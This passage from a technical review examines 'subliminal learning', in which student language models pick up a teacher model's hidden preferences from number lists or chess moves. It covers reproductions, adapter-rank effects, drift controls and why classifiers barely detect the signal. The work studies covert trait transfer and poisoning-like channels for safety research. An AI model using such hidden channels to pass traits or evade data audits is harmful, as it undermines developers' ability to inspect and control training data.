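|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) | 2.25 | (1.2, 0.6) |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.25 | (0.4, −0.2) |

The trait grows when the student trains on the first input but shrinks when it trains on the second, even though the inner product is still positive. On the second input, the student has to raise its output from 0 to 0.5, and lowering w₂ helps because x₂ is negative. More training on this input lowers the trait further, until the student matches the teacher's output exactly but has a trait of −0.2, compared with the teacher's 1. Training on both inputs would solve the problem in this example, since only the weights (1, 1) fit both.

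The trait shrinks in this example because the teacher's shift also changed the first weight. If the shift had been (0, 1), the input (1, −0.5) would have given a step proportional to (−0.5, 0.25), and the trait would have grown. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a classifier of handwritten digits. If the teacher's whole shift is one gradient step on one example of the task, then, to first order, the student's first step cannot make the student worse at that example. They call this case idealized and show that the algebra no longer guarantees this when the teacher trains for many steps on many examples, as a real fine-tuned teacher does.

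Zhang and Chen give an example in which starting from the same weights was not enough for a teacher to pass on a trait. They trained a network to recognise both digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student that started with the original network's weights learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a narrow network with a single hidden layer, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher did. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, because the weight changes behind the swapped labels barely affected the digit outputs.

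### A prompted teacher has no weight shift

The derivation has a more basic problem with the owl experiment. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so D and JD are zero and the formula predicts that the student won't move. The student does move, because the system prompt changes the teacher's outputs without changing its weights. If p is the change in those outputs on number requests, the student's first step is ηJ′p. This step brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's, but it can't align with a shift in the teacher's weights because there isn't one.

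The argument could still work if some weight shift E imitated the prompt. If JE is close to p, the step is close to ηJ′JE, whose inner product with E is not negative. But E would have to reproduce the prompt's effect on questions about animals as well as on requests for numbers, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that such a shift exists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) proposes that a prompt acts much like a vector added to the model's activations, which is one possible reason to expect such a shift. Even with a suitable E, the trait could shrink, as in the two-weight example. The original argument therefore fits the fine-tuned teachers of Tang and colleagues better than the prompted owl teacher that made the effect famous.

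### Adding noise to teacher and student

In the ICML workshop paper *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether models' links between animals and numbers come from meaning or are accidental. They added random noise to the weights of the open-weight models Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama, where they left the attention weights unchanged. These were the highest noise levels they tried at which the models could still follow the instructions for writing number lists. They reasoned that noise should obscure the links and weaken transfer if the links came from meaning, but that more noise should create more links if they were accidents of the weights.

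Over ten random seeds, the rise in preference for the teacher's animal was 1.9 times as large with noise as without it in Gemma, and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* on the conference's website gives 2.7 and 1.8. The full paper's figures of 1.9 and 1.3 are safer to use because the paper describes the runs that produced them.

The same noised copy served as both teacher and student, so the two models still had identical weights, and the experiment does not show how much they can differ before transfer fails. The result does favour accidental connections over meaningful ones as an explanation, though the noise might also have weakened the models' existing preferences and made them easier for any training to change. Training a student built on the noised model with neutral numbers would have measured that effect, but Hadley and Gultepe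 compared their students with the noised model before training. They acknowledge that the experiment does not establish noise as the cause of transfer in ordinary models, and that they did not try giving teacher and student different noise. Doing so would directly test how much shared weights matter. If they matter as much as the same-model results suggest, transfer should weaken as separate noise makes the two models more different.

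## Tree preferences, and telling transfer from drift

Nearly all the evidence concerns animals, but Cloud's team also made teachers that loved trees. All five tree students moved towards their teacher's favourite, as the animal students did, but Graphcore Research doesn't name the trees or give percentages. Nature Asia reports its headline figures as being for a "favourite animal or tree", but they probably describe owls alone, as they do in Live Science, so the size of the tree effect is unknown.

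According to a secondhand account of the study, a preference for sequoias passed between copies of GPT-4.1 nano through number lists but not through code. The account gives no rates, so code may have had a small effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that transfer in the original study also varied between traits when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems, which makes the sequoia report more believable. Transfer varied similarly in that paper's own experiment, in which animal-loving teachers reworded sentences unrelated to animals. Students of the dolphin teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. Owls gained 3.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

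Training on code did not make GPT-4.1 nano name sequoias more often, so not every kind of fine-tuning has this effect. But the comparison with code can't rule out that training on numbers favours sequoias regardless of the teacher's preference.

### How a tree can rise without a teacher that loves it

The probabilities of all answers to "What is your favorite tree?" sum to 100%, so one tree can gain merely because training made another less likely. As an invented example, suppose a model answers "oak" 70% of the time, and training on numbers lowers the logit of "oak" by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged.

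| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 70% | 46% |
| Maple | 20% | 36% |
| All other trees | 10% | 18% |

Maple gains 16 percentage points, a log-odds ratio of 0.81, although nothing in the training favoured it. If the teacher had preferred maple, this drift would have looked just like subliminal learning.

Every tree except oak grows by the same factor in this example, about 1.8. A tree that began at 0.2% would reach only 0.36%, so this kind of drift adds the most percentage points to answers that were already fairly common. Cloud's team seems to have picked its targets from such answers. According to Tang and colleagues, the team first tested which animals the reference model tended to prefer. If it chose trees the same way, drift could have produced sizeable gains.

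Drift can also make an answer less common. In tests by Nief and colleagues, untrained Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 9.5% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, it named them in 39.0% of answers with a rank-8 adapter, but in 1.4% with a rank-128 adapter. Transfer of the teacher's preference can't explain that eight-point drop from the untrained rate, so something else about the training changed the answers. It may also have affected the students whose rates rose.

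One possible cause is chance variation in which numbers the lists contain. Long and Paulo changed favourites through the choice of numbers alone, so a set of lists that happens to contain too many of some numbers might have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

A comparison with the neutral-number student would still miss any drift shared only by the students of prompted teachers. For example, a prompt about loving a tree might lead to numbers that push every student towards maples, whichever tree the prompt names.

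### Tree tests on open-weight models

Nief and colleagues tested tree preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, training students at a range of LoRA ranks as they had for animals. They describe the results for trees and favourite bands as noisier than those for animals. When a preference did transfer, it transferred best at intermediate ranks, with some exceptions.

The animal charts use the model before training as the baseline. If the tree charts do too, they don't separate transfer from drift. A peak at intermediate ranks would not separate them either, because the amount of drift may also depend on rank.

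Some of the noise could come from scoring by word search, as with the "wolverine" answers in the animal tests. A search for "pine" also finds "pineapple". If a sequoia teacher's student answered "redwood", the search would count it as a miss, even though the two trees are close relatives.

Tang and colleagues repeated their Pythia tests, which include matched neutral-number controls, with teachers that preferred a colour or a tree such as oak, maple or pine. Both kinds of preference passed through number lists when teacher and student were the same model.

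Results between different models were less consistent. When the researchers pooled all six tree and colour preferences, transfer was statistically significant for every kind of model pair they tried. But it was not significant for pine alone between OLMo models that differed in both initial weights and training text, or for maple alone between Pythia and OLMo. A pooled test can be significant because of a few preferences, so it doesn't show that tree preferences in general pass between different models. The sequoia was not among the ten candidate trees in a related experiment, so the researchers' work doesn't replicate the original team's sequoia result.

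That related experiment trained students on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position in ordinary text. When the researchers removed 33 tokens that spell tree names from the comparison, transfer of tree preferences fell sharply but did not disappear. Much of the signal came from tree names, which number lists don't contain, so the experiment adds little to the case for transfer through numbers.

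### Measuring every preference in every student

A confusion matrix helps tell transfer from shared drift. The researcher fixes a list of traits, trains one student for each, and scores every student on every trait. Rows are students and columns are traits, so the diagonal holds each student's score on its own teacher's trait. If a preference passes from teacher to student, the diagonal score should stand out from the rest of its row and column, whereas shared drift raises or lowers a whole column.

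Fixing the list beforehand also guards against reporting only the traits that worked. A researcher may still drop a trait that has no visible effect on answers even when installed in the model directly, since no student could display it. Dropping a trait because it failed to pass to the student would be selective reporting.

A simple statistical model splits each cell into parts. For the student in row i and the trait in column j,

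change in score = m + rᵢ + cⱼ + γdᵢⱼ + error

Each change is measured from the reference model, and m is the average change across all cells. rᵢ accounts for a student that scores high or low on every trait, and cⱼ captures shared drift, where a trait rises or falls in every student. dᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra change that comes from having a teacher with that trait. In a complete table, each row and each column contains exactly one diagonal cell, so the least-squares estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the other cells.

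The neutral-number student stays outside this calculation because its row has no diagonal cell, though it is still worth training as a control.

### An invented example with three trees

Suppose three teachers love oaks, maples and sequoias. The table gives the share of each model's answers that name each tree.

| Model | Oak | Maple | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 10% | 10% |
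| Neutral-number student | 21% | 14% | 9% |
| Student of the oak teacher | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Student of the maple teacher | 18% | 32% | 12% |
| Student of the sequoia teacher | 16% | 34% | 40% |

The maple teacher's apparent success in passing on its preference is drift. Its student names maples in 32% of answers, but the students of the oak and sequoia teachers name them in 30% and 34%, which also averages 32%. The maple teacher's preference therefore made no difference to how often its student named maples. All three tree preferences seem to have passed when the students are compared only with the two usual baselines. For maples, those baselines are 10% for the reference model and 14% for the neutral-number student, and the maple student's log-odds ratio against the neutral-number student is 1.06.

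Subtracting the reference model's shares gives the confusion matrix, in percentage points:

| Teacher's favourite | Oak | Maple | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | **+24** | +20 | −2 |
| Maple | −2 | **+22** | +2 |
| Sequoia | −4 | +24 | **+30** |

The diagonal averages 25.3 and the other six cells average 6.3, so γ is 19. That is good evidence of transfer somewhere in the table, but γ averages three gains that differ widely. Compared with the other two students in the same column, the gain is 27 points for oak, 30 for sequoia and zero for maple. To tell whether the preference for a particular tree transferred, readers need its column as well as γ.

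The table also can't show whether the oak result would happen again, because each teacher had only one student. Testing that would take several students per teacher, each trained on freshly written lists.

### The method on small Pythia models

A researcher has tried this analysis on Pythia models with 410 million weights, using tendencies to write about business, politics or entertainment instead of tree preferences. Steering vectors gave the teachers these tendencies. The training data came from 10,000 questions, each with two existing answers. The researcher identified which answer's probability the steering vector had raised more, and trained the student to favour that answer.

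| What the researcher measured | γ | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students' writing, scored by a classifier | 0.149 | 0.061 to 0.238 | 0.0005 |
| Strength of the trait in internal activations | 0.284 | 0.028 to 0.540 | 0.019 |

Both estimates favour transfer, but the p-values overstate the evidence. The analysis of the students' writing treats the scores as separate observations, although only three students produced them. A cruder test compares the correct pairing of students and teachers with every other possible pairing. Three students can be paired with three teachers in six ways, so the correct pairing would give the strongest diagonal by luck one time in six. Five traits would allow 120 pairings, which is one reason to prefer a larger table.

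A follow-up tested only the entertainment trait, using five versions of the model that differed in their random seed. Each version was paired as a teacher with every version as a student. Pairs in which teacher and student were the same version did not stand out. Two of the five versions could both pass on and acquire the trait, while the others mostly could not. With only one trait, the results can't be used to distinguish transfer from a general drift towards entertainment. They are more informative about the role of shared weights.

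The same researcher also saw transfer through number lists in these models but found it less reliable, so they did most of the work with the paired answers. The results are better evidence for the method than for any claim about numbers or favourite trees.

### Whether the tree evidence matches the animal evidence

For number lists, the closest thing to a full matrix is Tang and colleagues' animal test. They used teachers that preferred dogs, cats, lions or pigs, and measured the probability that students built on four Pythia models gave to each of ten animals. Relative to the controls, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by an average of 29 to 47 percentage points, depending on the animal, while the combined probability of the other nine fell by one or two points. The probability of the teacher's animal rose in all 16 combinations of animal and model, and no other animal gained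 more than 1.7 points in any of them. Shared drift can't produce that pattern. On unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic, the teacher's animal gained only 1.8 points, so the students had not just begun to insert its name everywhere.

The original study includes a rougher version of the same check for animals on Qwen2.5-7B. An unlabelled bar in its chart shows the result for students whose teachers loved other animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not rerun that version, and neither check covers trees.

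The tree evidence is therefore weaker. It makes a good case that preferences for some trees pass through numbers between copies of the same model, because Cloud's team and Tang's both found this on very different models, with neutral-number controls. It doesn't establish how large the effect is or how specific it is to the teacher's tree. It is also unclear how representative the trees were. Van der Weijden and colleagues found no protocol in the original study for extending the test to new kinds of favourite, and had to devise their own. Five successes out of five would be stronger evidence if the original team had chosen the five trees in advance than if it had screened many first.

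The missing comparison would take little extra work. A student's thousands of answers to "What is your favorite tree?" show how often it names each tree, so the answers Cloud's team collected to score its five tree students would also fill the other 20 cells of a five-by-five table of students and trees. Nief and colleagues could do the same with the answers from Qwen and Gemma, at each LoRA rank, without training another model.

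## The Zurich reproduction on three open-weight models

Van der Weijden and colleagues used the original team's code to repeat the animal experiment on models that anyone can download. Cloud's team had already tested one such model, Qwen2.5-7B. According to Nief and colleagues' summary of the preprint, Cloud's team trained the students with rank-8 adapters, and only the preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed to them.

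In the Zurich group's experiments, transfer was strong for some animals in one model, weaker in a second and almost absent in a third. These results are more mixed than the group's conclusion that a student trained on data from a teacher with a preference "reliably adopts that trait".

### Three models, ten animals and five training seeds

The three models are Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral. The researchers added Ministral because they wanted a European model alongside an Asian and a North American one, and it is close to Qwen in size. Their ten animals are the dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. The owl appears in their sample prompt but not in this list. Of the four successes that Nief and colleagues mention, the list includes only the panda and the phoenix.

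For each teacher, the researchers cut 30,000 replies to 10,000 and trained students on them for three epochs with rank-8 adapters. Each update used 66 replies, so training took about 455 updates. The settings were the same for all three models and for the students trained on neutral numbers.

Each teacher had five students, which differed only in their training seed. The seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the lists, but all five students saw the same 10,000 lists. If σ² is the variance between training runs on the same lists and τ² the variance between sets of lists, the average of five students has variance

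τ² + σ²/5

The group's 95% confidence intervals reflect only variation from the training seed, although Nief and colleagues found that the choice of number lists matters far more. Using fresh lists would have been feasible, since the group's 1,094 runs took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or under half an hour each.

### What matched the original Qwen chart

For Qwen, the new chart broadly resembles the original. Van der Weijden and colleagues found slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. Their untrained model named dragons more often than the original team's did, and training raised that rate by more percentage points, though not necessarily by a larger proportion.

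A slightly larger effect for eagles suggests that the original chart showed some effect too, but the Chicago summary doesn't list eagles among its four successes. The Chicago group cites the preprint and the Zurich group cites the journal version, so Cloud's team may have changed the experiment between the two versions. The Chicago group may also have counted only the clearest successes.

Another group's experiment supports the Zurich results for several animals. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) used the same adapter rank, learning rate and batch size as the Zurich group, with 7,500 lists per teacher and three training seeds. They measured the probability that a model begins its answer with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions. The table gives their results for the six animals that both groups tested on Qwen2.5-7B.

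| Animal | Untrained model | Neutral-number student | Student of a teacher that loves the animal | Model trained on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 16.6% | 17.0% | 59.1% | 13.1% |
| Dragon | 15.9% | 16.5% | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Eagle | 3.9% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 6.3% |
| Wolf | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dog | 10.2% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Elephant | 4.5% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Preferences for pandas, dragons and eagles rose by about 30 percentage points or more, while the preference for wolves did not change. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested owls, the best-known example of subliminal learning. The preference for owls rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, so the owl effect is weak in this model, at least with a rank-8 adapter.

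### Why dogs, elephants and tigers became less common

In the Zurich group's Qwen results, students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the student trained on neutral numbers did. The group gives these three only as examples, so at most seven of the ten animals were named more often. If increases and decreases were equally likely, seven or more of the ten would increase about 17% of the time. The evidence for transfer in Qwen therefore comes mainly from the size of the largest gains, not the number of animals that increased.

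The researchers treat each animal as one replication of the experiment, not as a separate hypothesis test. By that standard, at least three of ten replications failed in the model with the strongest effect, so "reliably" is too strong a word even without considering the Ministral results.

Two of the three failures look like drift from training on number lists, whatever their source. When Yanagisawa and colleagues trained Qwen on random numbers with no teacher, the probabilities of "dog" and "elephant" fell almost as far as they did after training on lists from teachers that preferred those animals (last column of the table). The teachers' preferences therefore probably did not transfer, rather than transferring in reverse. The group did not test tigers with random numbers.

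The neutral-number student misses this drift because it has very little to learn. Its lists come from the same model that it starts as, so they already follow its own probabilities. At the start of training, the average update for a prompt x is proportional to

Σ P(y | x) ∇ log P(y | x) = ∇ Σ P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible completions y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The format filter and the luck of the draw still push the student a little, but in the table it stays within one percentage point of the untrained model for every animal.

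A preference teacher's student, by contrast, has to learn an unfamiliar distribution of numbers, which may itself make "dog" less likely, regardless of the teacher's preference. The Zurich group's log-odds ratios can therefore combine transfer with drift caused by the unfamiliar numbers. They may understate transfer for dragons, since training on random numbers lowered the probability of "dragon" from 15.9% to 9.0%. Random numbers are an imperfect control, though, because they differ from the model's usual numbers in a different way than a teacher's lists do.

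### Half of Qwen's answers stopped being valid

Van der Weijden and colleagues also checked whether students were still answering the question. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to sort the answers into valid ones that name a single favourite, refusals, and replies that do neither clearly. About 99% of Qwen's answers about animals were valid both before training and after training on neutral numbers. For students of animal-loving teachers, the share fell to about 50%, and Llama put the rest in a category called "other/identity leak".

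Many of those replies may be the word "Qwen". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by a group at Stanford University, describes Qwen students that answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal. The Zurich group reads the loss of valid answers as a sign that subliminal learning destabilises how Qwen answers in general. But training on any unfamiliar numbers might have the same effect and, for the reason just given, the neutral-number student can't be used to rule that out.

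The loss changes the meaning of a target rate, which is a share of all 5,000 answers, valid or not. Let v be the share of valid answers and q the target animal's share of those. If the name appears in no other answers,

target rate = v × q

Suppose elephants make up 10% of valid answers both before and after training. If v, the share of answers that are valid, falls from 99% to 50%, the target rate falls from 9.9% to 5%, which gives a log-odds ratio of −0.74. This would look like a weaker preference for elephants, even though their share of valid answers had not changed. The same fall in v would hide part of the gain for an animal that became more popular, because at v = 50% a target rate of 40% means 80% of valid answers.

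A word search can also count too many answers. If a confused reply mentions pandas, the search counts it as a panda answer even though the judge rejects it. A search that matches parts of words would also count every "dragonfly" as a "dragon", and both animals are on the Zurich list.

The 50% is an average over all ten animals, so it can't be used to correct the target rate for any one of them. Publishing the valid share for each animal would show whether the rates for elephants, dogs and tigers fell because students named other animals more often or because more replies named no animal. Amjith and colleagues had already found that students may name cats as a favourite when their teacher hated cats. The Zurich result shows that a low target rate also doesn't necessarily mean the student prefers another animal.

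### Whether Ministral is immune

Ministral's students showed almost no effect in any category or task, and their share of valid answers barely changed. Van der Weijden and colleagues take this as a hint that developers may be able to avoid subliminal learning altogether. They suspect the cause is how Mistral trained the model to follow instructions, the format of its conversations, or how fine-tuning proceeds.

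Only the last of these is easy to test. The group used the same training settings for all three models, and settings that work for Qwen may not work for Ministral. The immunity could disappear with different settings.

Experiments on Llama models show that such a result can be misleading. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B across a range of adapter ranks, and Yanagisawa and colleagues measured an average gain of only 0.8 percentage points in the older Llama 3 8B. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt report meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of the four models they tested. But Hadley and Gultepe chose their settings for Llama 3.1 8B by trying many combinations and trained on 30,000 lists per teacher, and their students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

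The Stanford group saw very little transfer in Llama 3.1 8B with the usual method, even after trying different learning rates. Transfer did occur when they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. It also occurred when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers for the network to process. The number sequences therefore did contain the preference, even though the usual training transferred little of it to the student.

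Ministral's lists may carry preferences in the same way. The timing of the test might also matter, since Yanagisawa and colleagues found that an animal's probability can rise sharply during training and then fall before the end. Until someone varies the training, Ministral's result shows only that preferences did not transfer under one set of settings.

### Politicians and chess moves

The Zurich group also made teachers with a preference for an actor or a politician. The largest effect was in Qwen, which named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on neutral numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him. The log-odds ratio is about 8.6, but the baseline is so small that the gain of 78 percentage points is the safer measure.

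Qwen initially refused to answer 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians, and preference training made it refuse less often. Fewer refusals can't explain the result for Trump, since turning every refusal into his name would add at most 25 percentage points.

Overall, preferences for politicians passed significantly more strongly than those for animals. Preferences for actors also passed more strongly than those for animals, but not significantly so. The researchers suggest that models may represent socially loaded names more distinctively. The difference could also partly reflect how they selected the names. They took the animals from the original study but chose the politicians themselves, from names that the models gave often, sometimes or rarely.

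In another extension, teachers continued real chess openings instead of lists of numbers, adding up to ten moves (counting each player's turn separately). Preferences still passed, but less strongly than with numbers, and the drop was much larger for Qwen than for Gemma. The filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal, and the researchers think that illegal moves may have added noise. This explanation is unconvincing, because an illegal move comes from the same teacher and may carry its preference just as well as a legal one.

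### Fewer digits, stronger transfer

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on Qwen with numbers from 10 to 99 and then with single digits. Transfer grew stronger as the numbers got shorter for every animal except the panda. The researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken transfer by leaving the teacher less room to express a preference.

The capacity of the number sequences probably did not limit the transfer of preferences. Even 10,000 lists of ten single digits can hold about 330,000 bits, far more than it takes to identify one animal.

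The researchers suggest that a smaller range concentrates the preference in fewer tokens. Sampling statistics make this plausible. If the teacher used all numbers equally often, each number from 0 to 999 would appear about 100 times in 10,000 lists of ten, with a standard deviation of about 10, or 10%. Each single digit would appear about 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 95, or roughly 1%. The student could therefore estimate the teacher's number frequencies much more precisely from single digits. This helps only if a teacher limited to ten digits still departs from neutral frequencies by a similar proportion, which the researchers did not measure.

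Invalid answers are another possible explanation. If students trained on shorter numbers gave valid answers more often, the rates for nearly all the animals could rise without any stronger preference. The group reports the share of valid answers by model and category, but not by number length.

### A classifier that could barely tell the lists apart

The Zurich group also checked whether teachers with a preference produced different numbers from neutral ones. Qwen's panda teacher and its neutral counterpart both favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, and the peaks in their charts nearly coincided. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that scores each list by a weighted sum of its features, to tell preference lists from neutral ones. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that the two kinds of list are not meaningfully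 separable and that no specific number causes the preference.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of preference lists that the classifier correctly flags against the share of neutral lists that it wrongly flags, as the score needed for a flag varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen preference list scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. An AUC of 0.53 means the classifier ranks such a pair correctly 53 times in 100.

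That is a poor result for a single list, but a student trains on 10,000 of them. Suppose an auditor averages the scores of n lists from the same teacher. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUC for the averages is

Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.53))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Lists averaged | AUC |
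|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 lists from each teacher, the same weak classifier would almost always identify the right one. This calculation assumes that 0.53 is the classifier's true performance, but the Zurich group gives no confidence interval. If the test used 1,000 lists of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.013, so 0.53 would be a little more than two standard errors above chance.

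A logistic regression is also limited to the features its designer supplies. If those are counts of individual numbers, it will miss a teacher's habit of writing 519 after 641 but not after other numbers, although the student can learn such habits.

Hadley and Gultepe point out that the two kinds of list must differ somehow, or training on them would have no effect. They report that Cloud's team had also failed to identify the trait by having language models judge the data or by placing examples in a model's prompt.

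The Stanford group had more success using the reference model itself as the detector. They searched for a system prompt that would make the model most likely to write the lists. They first adjusted a set of vectors standing in for the prompt, then asked the model to put those vectors into words. They kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. They tried this on lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal.

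The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, so at least three of the five runs on the dog teacher's lists succeeded. Qwen's preference for dogs leaves a trace in its numbers, even though the Zurich group's students named dogs less often after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference.

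## The Chicago tests of adapter rank and system prompt

Number lists can contain enough information to identify a teacher's preference for dogs and still fail to make a student name dogs, so the student's training must matter as well as the numbers. Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA adapter and the system prompt when training Qwen2.5-7B. Both changed the results so much that the group called subliminal learning a "LoRA artifact". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since disputed that label with experiments on the same model.

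### Preference by adapter rank

For each animal, the Chicago group generated six sets of 10,000 valid replies, each with its own dataset seed, and trained students on them at ten ranks from 1 to 512. The group used the same main training settings as the Zurich reproduction and the same scoring, in which each of 50 questions is asked 100 times. Across all variations, the project took about 10,000 runs of just under an hour each. The table gives the target rates for students that had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and scoring.

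| Adapter rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 8 | **39.0%** | 22.8% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 | 29.8% | 19.9% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% | **50.4%** |
| 64 | 10.6% | 35.3% | **21.4%** | 46.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | **71.9%** | 13.5% | 37.1% |
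| 256 | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.1% | 22.0% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

As rank increases, all four rates rise to a peak and then fall, though not smoothly, which the group calls an inverted U. At its best rank, the rate for cats rose by 29.5 percentage points and the rate for owls by 20.1. But owls started from 1.3%, so their log-odds ratio against the untrained model is larger, at 3.0 compared with 1.8 for cats. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank, and full fine-tuning produced no transfer. The group saw a similar but noisier pattern for trees.

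The paper is inconsistent about where two of the peaks lie. Its main text puts the eagle's peak at rank 64, but the appendix table shows 35.3% there and 71.9% at rank 128. A chart caption also puts the wolf's peak at rank 64, but the table has it at rank 32, by only four points. The general rise and fall holds whichever version is right, but anyone who wants to train an eagle student at its best rank would need to test both 64 and 128.

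Nief and colleagues infer that at some ranks the adapter fits the teacher's numbers by learning the preference entangled with them. At other ranks it presumably fits them some other way, and they ask whether those students memorise the lists or learn simpler statistics of the digits. A larger adapter has more capacity to memorise, which could explain why the curve falls at high ranks.

The rise on the left is harder to explain by a lack of room. Any adapter's matrix product can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size:

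BA = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

Here u₁ and v₁ are vectors of length 1, v₁′ is the transpose of v₁, and σ₁ is the largest of the weights σ. When the group kept only the first term in each trained adapter, most of the effect remained for adapters trained at ranks below 64. A rank-1 adapter can therefore hold most of the preference, but training at rank 1 failed to find such a solution, and the owl students named owls in only 0.6% of answers.

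### One learning rate for every rank

The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of 0.0002 for every rank. These runs set α equal to r, and a calculation for the first update shows that the same learning rate then trains a low-rank adapter much more gently than a high-rank one.

Take one weight matrix and one input x. Let a = Ax be the r numbers that A passes to B, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the training loss with respect to output i. B starts at zero, so A has no gradient yet, and the gradient for the entry Bᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales its updates so that on the first step every entry moves by about the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient. Output i therefore changes by

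Σⱼ ΔBᵢⱼ aⱼ = −η sign(gᵢ) Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The last sum has r terms of similar size, so the change grows in proportion to r. At the same learning rate, the first step moves the outputs about 128 times as far with a rank-256 adapter as with a rank-2 adapter. Later steps are more complicated because A changes too.

If α stayed fixed while r varied, the factor α/r would cancel this growth. α also matters when two groups use the same rank. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports experiments with rank-8 adapters, an α of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001. By the same calculation, its students' first step is twice as large as that of the Chicago group's rank-8 students, even though its learning rate is lower.

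Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested whether using the same learning rate at every rank had produced the inverted U. They trained cat students at 0.0002 for every rank and saw the same rise and fall. When they instead tried several rates at each rank and kept the best, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and transfer declined as the rank increased. The same decline appeared for owls, dogs and dolphins, so a preference could transfer even for the animal that had shown no effect in the Chicago tests.

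"Best" here means the rate whose student expressed the preference most, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. This is a reasonable way to test whether a rank can transfer a preference, but a developer wouldn't choose a rate this way. When Feng and colleagues instead picked the rate that best predicted unseen number lists, transfer still declined with rank for cats and dolphins, while owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. A student tuned only to write good number lists might therefore never name owls.

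The direct comparison with the Chicago curve also uses a single published set of 10,000 lists, with three students per setting, but it removes the main evidence that a very low rank prevents transfer.

### Full fine-tuning with more lists

Students trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all their weights, barely acquired the preference from 10,000 or 25,800 lists, even with a tuned learning rate. The Chicago group's negative result therefore holds for training sets of about the size it used.

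Feng and colleagues then added more lists. The table gives some of their results, most of which come from one student each.

| Teacher's favourite and student's training | Number lists | Preference for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87% |
| Cat, full fine-tuning | 25,800 | 3% |
| Cat, rank 8 | 10,000 | 62% |
| Cat, rank 128 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Cat, rank 128 with an L2 penalty | 10,000 | 78% |
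| Owl, rank 256 | 250,000 | 96% |
| Owl, full fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 86% |

Full fine-tuning, which uses no adapter, also transferred the cat preference strongly with 500,000 lists, though the dog preference needed a million. This contradicts the Chicago claim that the effect disappears without LoRA.

The L2 penalty in the table multiplies every number in the adapter by a factor below 1 after each update, so a change lasts only if training keeps reinforcing it. Given the same number of lists, the rank-128 adapter learned the preference for cats with the penalty but not without it, so a high rank does not by itself prevent learning. With the penalty, about 87% of the squared size of the adapter's weight change lay along a single direction in each matrix.

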